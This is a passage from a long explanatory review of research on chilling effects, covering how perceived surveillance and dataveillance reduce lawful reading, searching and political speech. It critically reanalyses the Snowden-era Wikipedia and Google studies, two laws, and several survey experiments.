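# Measured effects of perceived algorithmic monitoring on political expression and organizing

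## What is a chilling effect, and how can being watched cause one?

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, reading or association because they fear consequences. The term comes from American constitutional law. According to Jonathon Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), Paul Freund first used it in a 1951 law review article, and the US Supreme Court adopted it in the late 1950s and 1960s, often in cases about anti-communist statutes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court worried that a strict Alabama libel rule would silence critics of officials even when their criticism was true, because they might doubt that they could prove it in court.

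Scholars later applied the idea to surveillance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued that government information gathering could have a chilling effect even without the prospect of prosecution. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that people could not sue over surveillance on the basis of such a chill, which it considered too speculative. Most attempts to measure the effect came after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents describing mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

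### The terms, with a case of each

In the summer of 2020, the US president signed an order suspending renewals of temporary work visas. A graduate student wrote on Twitter that they had wanted to comment on the news but held back, fearing for their own upcoming renewal. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) opens with this example of a chilling effect, in which fear of a consequence stopped a lawful comment. The student also self-censored, meaning they withheld an opinion they would otherwise have expressed. Chilling effects can also occur without self-censorship, as when fear stops someone from looking up an article on terrorism.

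Perceived monitoring is a person's belief that they are or may be watched, whether or not they are. Chula Vista, a California border town, has sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. Some residents feel constantly watched and others are afraid to use their own backyards, according to *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's book *Chilling Effects*. Those who are afraid stay indoors even though many of the drones are presumably on their way somewhere else.

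Dataveillance is the automated, continuous and untargeted collection and analysis of digital traces by states or companies. When someone looks up directions, watches a series or messages a friend, companies keep records of it even though nobody suspects the person of anything. Storage is cheap enough for them to keep the data in case it becomes useful.

Inferential monitoring deduces people's views, identity or intentions from data in which they never stated them. The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles, including posts, preferences and group memberships, and used it to build psychological profiles of voters. Even a user who had never mentioned politics could have a profile meant to help sway her vote. Staying silent about politics therefore offers little protection, and a cautious person would have to hold back about hobbies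 and friendships too.

### Deterrence and preemption

Surveillance can also reduce political activity without changing anyone's mind. Deterrence means fewer people act because they fear being identified and punished. Preemption means authorities stop organizers before they act, so activity falls without anyone choosing to stay silent.

In August 2020, dozens of police officers surrounded the New York apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, apparently because he had used a megaphone at a protest months earlier. The police later confirmed that they had used facial recognition in the investigation. If they had jailed him and so prevented the next march, that would have been preemption. Instead, they left without arresting him, and the charges that followed did not lead to a conviction. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* reports that Ingram scaled back his campaigning anyway,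 which is an example of deterrence.

Prevention and deterrence both reduce the number of protests. Suppose a city that normally sees 40 marches a year sees 30. If police detained the organizers of ten marches in advance, the people who would have joined are as willing as ever, and marches should return once the arrests stop. If ten groups decided not to march because they feared being watched, there may be no arrests to explain the drop, and removing the cameras might not help until people believe they are gone. Only deterrence is a chilling effect, because it changes what people choose. The two do reinforce each other, since neighbours who saw the police at Ingram's door could decide not to protest themselves.

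### Fear of punishment

The standard legal account goes back to a 1978 article by Frederick Schauer, who treated the chilling effect as a branch of decision theory. A person weighs the value of a lawful act against the risk that someone will punish it anyway, since statutes are vague, courts make mistakes and a legal defence costs money. For surveillance, that risk breaks down into steps. A person speaks if

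**benefit > P(noticed) × P(identified) × P(punished) × cost**

P(noticed) is the chance that someone with power notices the act. P(identified) is the chance that they can then tell who did it, and P(punished) is the chance that they then punish that person. Cost is what the person would lose if punished. All four are the person's own estimates, and the true values matter only as far as they affect those estimates.

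Suppose a visa holder wants to post a criticism of the government and would give up 20 dollars rather than keep quiet. Losing the visa would cost her 100,000 dollars. She puts the chance that an official notices the post at 1%, the chance that they then tie it to her at 50%, and the chance that they then refuse her visa at 2%. The expected cost is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 10 dollars, so she posts. If she then reads that the visa office has begun to scan social media automatically, she may raise the chance of notice to 10%. The expected cost is now 100 dollars, so she stays silent. For a citizen who faces the same odds but could lose at most 1,000 dollars, the expected cost rises from 10 cents to one dollar, and he posts either way.

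The size of a chilling effect across a population therefore depends on how many people were already close to staying silent. Among people in the visa holder's position, those who stop posting are the ones who value it at between 10 and 100 dollars. If hardly anyone is in that range, a tenfold jump in perceived monitoring produces almost no measurable change.

Cheap monitoring also doesn't necessarily raise every factor. If officials notice ten times as many posts but only have the staff to act on the same number as before, the chance that a noticed post leads to punishment drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the expected cost returns to 10 dollars. That reassures the visa holder only if she knows about the staffing limit, and she is more likely to hear about the scanning.

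Penney thinks this approach is weak. Psychology experiments show that people often do not decide by cost-benefit analysis, and most people know little about the law that is supposed to deter them. Studies of criminal deterrence mostly find small effects. His own research found that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the Snowden leaks, although reading the articles was legal and the press had reported no arrests for it.

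The Wikipedia case counts more against Schauer's version, in which the feared harm is legal, than against the formula. A reader may fear being put on a watch list, being questioned at an airport, or having a stranger know what they read, which is close to the privacy harm Solove had in mind. The benefit of reading one encyclopedia article is also tiny, so a tiny worry can outweigh it. The point about calculation is harder to answer. The formula is probably more useful as a list of what would have to change for fear to silence someone than as a description of how that person thinks.

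### Conformity

Penney's own theory is that people who are unsure what a watcher wants, or which remark could cause trouble, look for the prevailing norm and follow it. Under this theory, they sometimes fall silent but more often speak and act more conventionally. In *The Conforming Effect*, Kaminski and Witnov (2015) had already used social psychology to make a similar argument, that people under surveillance conform to perceived group norms even when they don't realize they are doing so.

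Unnoticed conformity does not fit the definition of a chilling effect well, since a person who does not notice the adjustment can hardly be said to fear anything. It is also hard to measure. If the members of a forum write as much as before but more blandly, a count of posts will not show a chilling effect. Penney points out that where abuse or polarization is the local norm, pressure to conform can produce more of it, which the punishment account does not obviously explain. He also expects the effect to grow as the threat becomes more personal.

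In a related theory, the spiral of silence, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann (1974) proposed that people who sense that their view is in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the view look rarer than it is, which leads others who hold it to keep quiet too. This can happen without surveillance. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, distinguish this fear of social isolation from the added effect of perceived surveillance, which chilling-effect research tries to measure separately. For example, a government supporter in a village that hates the government may keep quiet at the bar even though he has no reason to fear state surveillance. Elizabeth Stoycheff combined the two ideas in a 2016 experiment that tested whether awareness of surveillance changes how much people's willingness to speak depends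 on what they think most others believe (abstract in Schneier, 2016, *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions*).

### What people expect of each other

The value and risk of joining a march, unlike those of posting a comment, depend on how many other people turn up. If the police can process 50 arrests in an evening, a marcher faces a 1 in 200 chance of arrest in a crowd of 10,000 and a 1 in 10 chance in a crowd of 500. The smaller march also achieves less. So someone who doesn't fear cameras may still stay home because she expects the cameras to keep others home. Her expectation is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people think or will do.

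People's expectations about how many others will turn out can multiply a small initial deterrent effect. Say 1,000 people plan to march and new cameras scare off 100. If every two absences lead, on average, one more person to stay away, another 50 drop out, then 25, and so on, until the march has lost 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200 people. An experiment on isolated individuals would detect only the first 100. This rate is only an assumption, and the effect could even run the other way, since some people may go because they expect a thin turnout and feel needed. If every two absences drew one person in, the loss would settle at about 67.

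### From a news story to an unwritten post

Büchi and colleagues propose a chain of steps that researchers could in principle observe. It begins with a salience shock, an event such as a data scandal that makes people think about monitoring that was often already happening. Smaller triggers work too, such as an oddly specific advertisement that appears on one device after a search on another. *Triggers of a Sense of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Festic and colleagues, 2025) studies this first step. The trigger raises a person's sense of dataveillance, the feeling that their digital traces are being watched. They then think bad outcomes from communicating online are more likely, their attitude toward it becomes less favourable, and their intention to post or search weakens. The final step is self-inhibition, in which they refrain from lawful communication.

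The later links come from the theory of planned behaviour, the psychologist Icek Ajzen's account of how beliefs turn into action, in which intention depends on a person's attitude to the act, perceived social norms and whether the person feels able to do it. In Büchi and colleagues' model, surveillance affects intention mainly through attitude. This makes the model similar to the expected-cost formula, but it does not require much conscious calculation, which partly answers Penney's complaint. Conformity would enter through the norms. Daoust Braun (2026) gives two imaginary examples. Anna likes to look up the politics she reads about, and Max has friends who expect him to comment on their posts. Both sometimes hold back after hearing about data scandals, but it would take more worry to stop Max because a social norm pushes him to speak.

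The model is a hypothesis in which communication drops after each shock and only partly recovers, so the losses add up. Five scandals that each permanently removed 1% of the original amount would leave it 5% lower, though none of them alone would stand out in the data a year later. Büchi and colleagues cite evidence that public interest in privacy after the Snowden leaks was short-lived, and they expect some people to respond to dataveillance by protecting their data better or monitoring those who collect it, rather than by communicating less.

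### Silence or backlash: the 1975 experiment

People may also react to surveillance by speaking up. In 1975, the psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo compared two theories that predict opposite reactions. According to deindividuation theory, people like to stand out in friendly surroundings but want to disappear in threatening ones, so they hide their opinions when a watcher singles them out. According to reactance theory, people want to reassert a freedom when it is threatened, so they should state their opinions more firmly and attack whoever made the threat.

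White and Zimbardo asked participants for their opinions about marijuana. They told some that they would be videotaped and the tapes sent to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and separately varied whether they actually taped them. Comparing the four groups (threat and taping, threat only, taping only, neither) separates the effect of believing one is being recorded from the effect of the recording itself. They concluded that surveillance inhibits free speech "at a price of increased disrespect for the government and society itself", as quoted in Hacking With Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014). A researcher who recorded only what participants said would have missed this disrespect and mistaken their restraint for plain compliance.

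The experiment probably shows a stronger chill than one about road tolls would, because marijuana was illegal and a favourable opinion of it could sound like a confession. Marder, Joinson and colleagues (2016) note in *The Extended Chilling Effect of Facebook* that other psychologists have strongly questioned deindividuation as an explanation, although findings that surveillance and identifiability change behaviour have held up.

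### Four ways to detect speech that did not happen

Researchers can't count unwritten posts, so they have to infer them, most simply by asking people. Büchi and colleagues surveyed 1,202 Swiss internet users, and 45% agreed that they do not always share their opinion online because such data traces could harm them. For the same reason, 20% said they avoid information on certain topics. The main bias of self-report is that respondents have to identify the cause of their own behaviour, and the question suggests one. Someone who rarely posts because it bores them may agree that they fear harm from data traces because that seems a more respectable reason. Self-report can also underestimate self-censorship, since the most frightened people may not tell a pollster anything. This is why researchers are interested in item non-response, declining to answer a survey question, as a measure of self-censorship.

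A randomised experiment assigns some people by chance to a reminder of surveillance and compares them with people who got none. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference beyond luck must come from the reminder. Festic and colleagues did this repeatedly with the same participants over six weeks. The main bias comes from the artificial setting. A reminder on a researcher's screen is more prominent than surveillance in daily life, and participants often report their comfort or intentions rather than their actions. The comparison group also already lives with surveillance through their data, so an experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder, and the total chilling effect may be larger.

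A before-and-after time series tracks people's actual behaviour before and after surveillance became news. Penney used monthly views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles over 32 months around June 2013. The readers did not know that anyone was studying them. The main source of bias is that anything else that changed at about the same time can affect the results. Interest in terrorism, for example, rises after an attack and fades again whether or not anyone is watching. Researchers usually address this with a comparison series, which works only as well as the two sets of articles resemble each other. Penney checked whether views of articles on infrastructure, security and generally popular topics dropped in a similar way.

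The remaining design compares places with more surveillance to places with less. It can capture real protests and the effect of people's expectations about each other, which individual experiments miss. Its main bias arises because authorities do not place cameras at random. In Chula Vista, a *WIRED* analysis found more drone exposure in poorer neighbourhoods, so a simple comparison of districts would confuse the effects of drones with those of poverty. Where police install cameras because they expect protest, the watched places may have more protest than others, which could hide a real chilling effect or even make surveillance seem to encourage protest.

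### Percentage points, relative change and odds ratios

Researchers report these effects in different units. Suppose 70% of people would sign a petition, but only 67% would if they felt watched. The drop is 3 percentage points. The relative drop is 3/70, or about 4% of the starting level. The odds ratio compares the odds of signing, which are the share who sign divided by the share who do not. The odds fall from 70/30 = 2.33 to 67/33 = 2.03, so the odds ratio is 2.03/2.33 = 0.87. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 means that fewer people act.

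| Share who act, before and after | Percentage points | Relative change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% → 67% | −3 | −4% | 0.87 |
| 70% → 53.8% | −16.2 | −23% | 0.50 |
| 2% → 1% | −1 | −50% | 0.49 |

The lower two rows have nearly the same odds ratio, but among 1,000 people the middle row means 162 fewer signatures and the bottom row means 10 fewer. For rare acts such as attending a protest, a large relative change can involve few people, though ten people may be the protest's organizers. Converting an odds ratio OR into percentages requires the starting share p, written as a fraction. The new share is OR × p ÷ (1 − p + OR × p), so an odds ratio of 0.5 at a starting share of 0.7 gives 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 53.8%. Page views and search volumes are counts, not shares of people who act, so only the relative change is available for them.

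## Did people change what they read and wrote online after surveillance became news or law?

On June 6, 2013, the journalist Glenn Greenwald began publishing the documents that Snowden had leaked. They described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from nine American technology companies. According to one slide, collection from Google began in January 2009. Because the monitoring was years old but many more people learned about it that June, researchers have used the date to estimate how perceived monitoring affects what people look up.

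### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, chose Wikipedia articles that a nervous reader might avoid, using a list of keywords with which the US Department of Homeland Security monitors social media. The list's terrorism terms include "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but also "Nigeria", "pirates" and "recruitment". He matched 48 of them to English Wikipedia articles and added up the monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. The views are page loads from anywhere in the world, so they don't show how many people read the articles or where they lived.

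To check that the topics felt risky, Penney asked 415 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate each one from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.95 for the likelihood of getting into trouble with the government for looking up a topic, and 2.62 for the likelihood that they would avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring. The avoidance rating was 3.46 for "improvised explosive device" and 2.07 for "Nigeria". Penney takes the 2.62 as a sign that monitoring would put people off, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3, so the average rater leaned slightly towards reading on.

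He analysed the totals as an interrupted time series, the before-and-after design from the previous section. His method, segmented regression, fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it:

**views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × since + error**

*Time* numbers the months from 1 (January 2012) to 32 (August 2014). *After* is 0 through May 2013 and 1 from June 2013 on. *Since* is 0 through May 2013, 1 in June, 2 in July and so on. β₀ is the starting level of the series, and β₁ is the number of views it gained each month before the leaks. β₂ is the sudden jump or drop in June 2013, and β₃ is the change in monthly growth from then on. An immediate, lasting chill would make β₂ negative, and one that deepened each month would also make β₃ negative.

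For all 48 articles, the model estimates that views started at about 2.35 million a month (β₀) and rose by 47,000 a month (β₁). In June 2013, month 18, views dropped by 995,000 (β₂) and the monthly slope fell by 36,000 (β₃). The old trend would have given 3.20 million views that month, but the model puts the figure at 2.17 million. The immediate drop equals 34% of May's actual total of 2.96 million. The change in slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.187). If the slope had not really changed, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large about one time in five.

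Accounts of this study put the drop at about 20% to over 30%, all based on the same data. The lowest figure comes from comparing the average month before the leaks (2.78 million views) with the average month after (2.25 million), a fall of 19%. But traffic had been growing, so the earlier average understates the level reached by May 2013. The regression measures the drop from the level the upward trend had reached, which gives a larger figure.

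The article on Hamas accounts for most of the remaining difference. It usually drew about 72,000 views a month, but it drew 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, both months when Israel and Hamas were at war. Penney reran the analysis without it, and then with only the 30 articles that his raters found most sensitive.

| Articles | Fall in monthly views | Share of earlier views |
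|---|---|---|
| All 48, average month before and after | 527,000 | 19% |
| All 48, regression | 995,000 | 34% |
| 47, without Hamas | 694,000 | 24% |
| 30 most sensitive | 226,000 | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security (comparison) | 91,000 | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure (comparison) | 13,000 | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia (comparison) | 1.5 billion | 15% |

Whether views rose or fell after June 2013 also depends on the Hamas article. With it, the 48 articles gained about 12,000 views a month; without it, the other 47 lost 26,000 a month. Penney bases his suggestion of a long-term, possibly permanent, chill on that decline. Leaving out an extreme outlier is reasonable, but in July 2014, more than a year after the leaks, readers opened an article from a government terrorism list over a million times because they wanted to follow a war, so any chill was weak enough for ordinary curiosity to overcome.

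### Other reasons for the drop

Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell in June 2013, by 15%. Part of that drop could be seasonal, since students presumably look up less in the summer. Penney's equation doesn't control for the time of year, and his data include two summers after the leaks but only one before. He responds by subtracting the whole 15% from the roughly 25% drop in traffic to the 47 articles, which leaves about 10 points.

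Views of his 34 comparison articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" and "Port authority", fell by only 2%. Views of his 26 very popular comparison articles, such as "Breaking Bad", did not change significantly either.

The comparison with articles on domestic security agencies is less clear-cut. After Penney removed two outliers, views of the remaining 23 fell by a little over 19%. He describes that fall as not statistically significant, but the p-value in his table is 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. He then corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, which makes the results of an ordinary regression look more certain than they are. With the correction, the fall shrank to 7%, while the fall for the 30 sensitive articles stayed at 25%. The extra drop in the sensitive articles is therefore either 7 or 18 points, depending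 on whether the correction is used.

Another weakness of Penney's article counts is that they cover only desktop views, as *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* pointed out in The Signpost, a newspaper run by Wikipedia's volunteers. Readers were moving to their phones during those years, and the all-Wikipedia total used for comparison covers every platform. When a reader switched from a laptop to a phone, their views therefore dropped out of the counts for the 48 articles but stayed in the total.

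The switch to phones can't easily explain the sudden drop in June, but it could explain a good part of the long decline that followed. People changed devices gradually, so the switch should have reduced views over many months rather than all at once. It should also have reduced views of the infrastructure articles, which did lose about 11,000 views a month throughout but had no sudden drop in June.

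The harder objection is that interest in terrorism may have been fading anyway. Two bombs went off at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, seven weeks before the first leak. Penney's coefficients for the 30 most sensitive articles imply about 470,000 views in January 2012 and 890,000 in May 2013, while traffic to the domestic security articles hardly grew. A near-doubling in 17 months is unlikely to be a steady trend that would have continued, but the model extrapolates it as one.

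The same coefficients put the 30 articles at about 650,000 views in June 2013 and 480,000 in August 2014. Readership had fallen sharply since spring 2013, which returned it almost exactly to its January 2012 level, despite the move to phones. The model doesn't establish which baseline is right. The monthly counts were public, so someone could test this by refitting the model without April and May 2013.

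The sensitivity ratings are supposed to help here, because fear should reduce views of the pages on car bombs more than views of the page on Nigeria. The published regressions for all 47 articles and for the 30 most sensitive use the same equation and months, so subtracting the coefficients gives the result for the 17 articles that Penney left out of the sensitive group. Sixteen of them are the ones his raters worried about least, including "Iraq", "Pirates" and "Nationalism". Views of the 17 fell by about 468,000 in total, or roughly 23%, compared with 26% for the sensitive group.

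The three-point gap gives little support to the idea that Wikipedia readers avoided topics in proportion to how risky they seemed, even though the comparison isn't clean. The seventeenth article is "Ammonium nitrate", an ingredient of explosives, which Penney dropped because of one month of extreme traffic. A spike like that just before June would exaggerate the fall in the less sensitive group.

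A sudden drop in traffic remains in June 2013, and it was about 10 percentage points larger for the terrorism articles than for Wikipedia as a whole. Some of it is probably due to fear of surveillance and some is probably due to fading interest in the Boston Marathon bombing, but I see no way to separate the two using these totals alone.

### Google searches

Google's data allow a better test because the search terms vary more in how risky they seem. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, collected weekly figures for 282 terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. A later version extended the sample to 41 countries. Catherine Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalls in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that she suspected beforehand there would be no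 effect, while Alex Marthews, who runs an advocacy group called Digital Fourth, thought there might be one.

Some of the terms were on the Homeland Security list that Penney later used. Another 101 were terms, such as "eating disorder", that people at a startup centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, thought would be embarrassing. The remaining 50 were Google's most popular searches of 2013, included as a neutral group.

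Close to 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers then rated one term each, with about 20 raters per term. They scored from 1 to 5 how likely the search was to get them into trouble with the government, an employer, their family or a friend. For trouble with the government, "pipe bomb" scored 4 and "agriculture" scored 1.05, although both were on the Homeland Security list. The average was only 1.55, and the researchers used it to divide the terms into high and low risk, so "national preparedness" counted as high risk with a score of 1.60.

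A longer draft, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), sets out the model:

**search volume = β × (sensitivity × after) + term effect + country effect + week effect + error**

The term effect controls for people always searching for some things more than others, and the week effect controls for anything that moves all searches together, such as a holiday. β measures the difference between how searches for sensitive and harmless terms changed after June 6. If the Snowden news only took up people's time, so that they searched less for everything else, the week effect would account for the drop and β would stay at zero.

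In the United States, searches for terms with above-average government risk fell by 3.3 points on Google's 0-to-100 index. Across all eleven countries they fell by 2.1 points. On the full rating scale, each additional point of rated risk was associated with a further fall of 2.2 index points in the United States. On that estimate, searches for "pipe bomb" should have fallen about 6.6 points more than searches for "agriculture". This pattern of larger falls for riskier terms is nearly absent from the Wikipedia data.

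The size of the fall as a percentage is less clear. Tucker's 2014 account gives about 5% for government-sensitive terms in the United States, the figure usually quoted. The 2015 draft gives roughly 10% across the eleven countries, but its own coefficient, 2.1 points against an average index of 13.3, implies nearly 16%.

One problem with the search data is that Google publishes a term's share of all searches, rescaled, rather than the number of searches. If total searches grow while searches for "anthrax" stay the same, the index for "anthrax" falls even though nobody has held back. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, noted that total searches kept growing. It described the change as small but definite, and called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for "forbidden" words a wild exaggeration. Comparison with neutral terms corrects for growth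 in the total, as long as the neutral and sensitive terms would otherwise have moved in the same way.

Marthews and Tucker reran the analysis for 2012 with a pretend leak in the same week of June and found no effect, so a regular summer dip is an unlikely cause. They also narrowed the window to five weeks on either side of June 6, and the American estimate fell only from 2.2 index points to 2.0. That window opened in early May, more than two weeks after the Boston bombing, so it excludes the worst of the run-up that complicates the Wikipedia study. Interest in bombs may still have been unusually high in May, but it had less room to decline.

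Their check on news coverage can't show whether the news drew people away from sensitive topics in particular. They added the number of news stories about the NSA and Snowden in each country and week, and the estimates for sensitive terms stayed the same to the last decimal. But that variable captures only how coverage moved all searches at once. When they analyzed the United States alone, the software dropped the variable because the week effects already accounted for it.

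Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that could cause trouble with a friend, while Americans did not. The fear-of-punishment account from the previous section does not fit this well, because someone in Brazil has little reason to think the NSA will tell her friends about her searches. Marthews and Tucker cautiously suggest that these users reacted instinctively to learning that searches are not private.

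They also split the ten foreign countries by how acceptable each country's public found American monitoring, and searches for government-sensitive terms fell by almost the same amount in both halves. Ten countries are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and Google had only a small share of searches in China and South Korea.

### Moving to another search engine

A person who stops searching Google for "dirty bomb" may still be reading about dirty bombs. Use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose after the leaks, but by the end of 2013 its traffic was only 0.4% of Google's, which the 2015 draft treats as too small to matter much.

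Whether a move to DuckDuckGo could explain the fall in sensitive Google searches depends on which searches people moved. Suppose that one Google search in 200 is sensitive. A 5% fall in those searches is then 0.025% of all Google searches, and DuckDuckGo's traffic was 16 times that amount. If even a sixteenth of its users' searches were sensitive ones that they would once have made on Google, moving could account for the entire fall. The share of one in 200 is my assumption, but even without it, a small search engine's traffic is large compared with a small change in a rare kind of search.

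This affects how to interpret the Google result. Someone who moves to a more private search engine because of perceived monitoring has changed her behaviour, but she still finds out what she wanted to know. Penney's article views measure reading more directly, although he notes that his readers could also have found the same content elsewhere.

### A company as the watcher

In March 2012 Google made a change that, unlike the leaks, did not involve a government. It began to combine the data it held about each user across its services, such as search, email and video, so a search for "bankruptcy" could now be in the same profile as the user's mail. Searches for sensitive terms then fell by an estimated 3–7% compared with popular harmless ones such as "weather" and "Netflix", and the fall was largest for health topics.

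The terms in this case, such as "abortion", "HIV" and "Viagra", have nothing to do with terrorism. Finding an effect of similar size after a different event makes it less likely that Boston accounts for all of the 2013 effect. It also suggests that dataveillance can deter people even when punishment is unlikely. The reaction was no stronger in American states with many privacy laws, where people might be expected to care more about privacy, than in states with few. That is a little surprising if concern about privacy caused the reaction, though state laws may be a poor guide to what residents feel.

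### How long did it last?

The estimates differ most on how long the changes lasted. The reaction to Google's merger of user data lasted one to two months. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor from May 2013 to January 2014. According to Penney, Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour right after the leaks but that the changes "faded quickly".

Marthews and Tucker found that the effect did not fade within 2013. The American estimate for the whole year is as large as the estimate for the ten weeks around the leaks, and outside the United States the effect grew somewhat, from 0.9 index points to 1.1. They suggest that people abroad took longer to realize what the leaks meant for them. Penney's data run to August 2014 and show a continuing decline, but the move to phones and the return to the level of early 2012 weaken this finding the most.

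These results are partly compatible. Preibusch studied what people did to protect their privacy, which takes effort and which they may give up once the news moves on. Avoiding a search takes no effort, so that change could last longer. But nobody has shown a lasting effect on reading or searching with data that also rule out other explanations. I put more weight on findings about the months right after an event than on claims of a permanent effect.

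Marthews and Tucker are more confident in their chapter *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017). They argue that studies like these allow lawmakers to stop asking whether a chilling effect exists and discuss what to do about it. I think they are probably right that it exists, at least for searches in 2013. But there is little evidence about how large the effect is or how long it lasts, which would matter a good deal to a lawmaker weighing it against something else.

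### Two laws

The leaks changed what people knew about monitoring, while a new law can change what happens to them if someone notices what they write. Two cases show how much the effects of such a law can vary.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), passed in 2017, required large platforms to delete obviously unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint or face fines of up to 50 million euros. Critics feared that platforms would delete too much and that users would grow cautious. Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined more than seven million Facebook comments and found little sign of self-censorship.

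The expected-cost formula offers one explanation for the null result. The fines fell on companies, and the law covered speech that was already a crime in Germany. A user with a lawful opinion risked little more than losing a comment, so her expected cost of posting barely changed. The law also gave her no notice that someone new was watching. The result is good evidence that pressure on platforms to delete posts need not silence their users, but it is much weaker evidence about monitoring that can trace a post to the person who wrote it.

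Hong Kong's national security law of June 2020 made secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces punishable by up to life in prison, in terms broad enough that residents could not be sure which slogans were safe. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed a panel of 504 people and found that those who were more afraid managed their privacy more carefully but also engaged more on social media, contrary to the expectation that fear of such severe punishment would silence people.

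One reading is that people who feel threatened take precautions and then carry on, perhaps with more determination, as reactance theory would predict. But the people with the most to say also have the most to fear, so they may post more than others even after fear has made them post less. Suppose that before the law an activist posted ten times a month and her neighbour, who never wrote about politics, posted twice. The law frightens the activist into posting six times, and the neighbour doesn't notice it. In a survey taken afterwards, the activist is still three times as active as her neighbour, although she posts four fewer times a month than before. Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps only if the researchers compare each person with her own earlier behaviour and the first interviews took place before people became afraid.

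The panel would also miss people who were frightened enough to leave Hong Kong or to refuse to answer questions about the law. If the others moved their conversations into closed groups, a count of public posts could fall while a survey showed engagement rising, and both could be accurate.

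## Do people say less when an experiment reminds them they are watched?

An experimenter can choose at random who gets a reminder of surveillance, whereas laws and leaks reach everybody at once. Stoycheff randomized these reminders in her 2016 experiment on Facebook, *Under Surveillance*.

### An invented Facebook post

In January 2015, 255 American adults filled in an online questionnaire. The software showed 121 of them, chosen at random, the same notice three times. In the notice, the researchers promised to do their best to keep answers confidential, but warned that the NSA monitors citizens online and that they could do nothing about it. The other participants saw no notice. Everyone then looked at an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes on the Islamic State and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to like it, share it, comment on it or write their own post on the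 subject.

Participants also gave their view of the airstrikes and guessed what most Americans thought. Stoycheff used the gap between the two answers to measure how outnumbered each person felt. Finally, participants rated three arguments for government surveillance, including the claim that the state may track people who have nothing to hide.

On average, reading the notice had no detectable effect on participants' willingness to speak, even among those who felt outnumbered. Stoycheff found an effect only after taking into account whether participants accepted surveillance. Most did, at least to some degree, and the notice made those among them who felt outnumbered less willing to speak. The few who firmly rejected surveillance were as willing to speak with the notice as without it, whatever they thought the majority believed.

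It seems odd that surveillance should silence the people who approve of it. Stoycheff's explanation is that many of those who rejected surveillance may speak up regardless, since they knew more about politics and were somewhat less prone to self-censorship in general. Others may dislike surveillance so much that they never post about politics, so the notice couldn't make them post less. The people who approved behaved much as Penney's conformity theory predicts, speaking freely when they thought most Americans agreed with them and holding back when they didn't.

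The result is fragile, though. Splitting 255 people by notice, by how outnumbered they feel and by what they think of surveillance leaves eight groups of about 32. Participants also answered the questions about the majority and about surveillance after some of them had read the notice. Reading that the NSA is watching may lead some people to decide that surveillance is acceptable, which would move them to a different group, and random assignment would then no longer guarantee that the groups are alike. Since the two simpler tests found nothing, the pattern is better treated as a hypothesis for a larger study.

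### Cookies and content moderation

In a later experiment with 540 Americans, *Cookies and Content Moderation* (2023), Stoycheff replaced the NSA notice with an everyday website privacy policy. One version mentioned cookies, the small files that let a site recognise and track its visitors. Another mentioned content moderation, the removal of posts that break a site's rules. Both caused negative feelings, but only the one mentioning cookies had a chilling effect on political activity.

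As with the German law on deleting posts, the reason may be that a moderator can only delete a comment, while a cookie can link it to the person who wrote it.

Some participants also read that the cookies or the moderation served national security. This reduced some of their fear, but they held back no less. That is hard to explain if fear is what makes people hold back. Perhaps the remaining fear was enough, or perhaps people hold back out of habit when they read that a site is tracking them, and notice the fear separately.

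### Nineteen prompts in six weeks

Stoycheff compared different people, while Festic and colleagues compared each person with themselves. This makes small effects easier to see because it removes the large differences between talkative and quiet people. In September and October 2023, they sent 19 prompts to a panel of 1,026 German-speaking Swiss internet users. The analysis included the 827 who completed at least 12 prompts.

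Each prompt consisted of a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic such as online dating or health apps. Each time, there was a 70% chance, drawn at random, that both would mention dataveillance. For one topic, the ordinary article covered new abortion bans in US states, and the dataveillance version covered women deleting their period-tracking apps because of those bans. The researchers told participants that the study was about reading news online. In later focus groups, few participants had noticed any difference between the versions, and none had guessed the study's purpose.

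After each article, participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online. The researchers also asked whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it, and asked those who did to paste a link to what they had found. Some topics also had a personal question, such as whether participants had been vaccinated against Covid, which they could answer with "I don't feel comfortable answering this question online."

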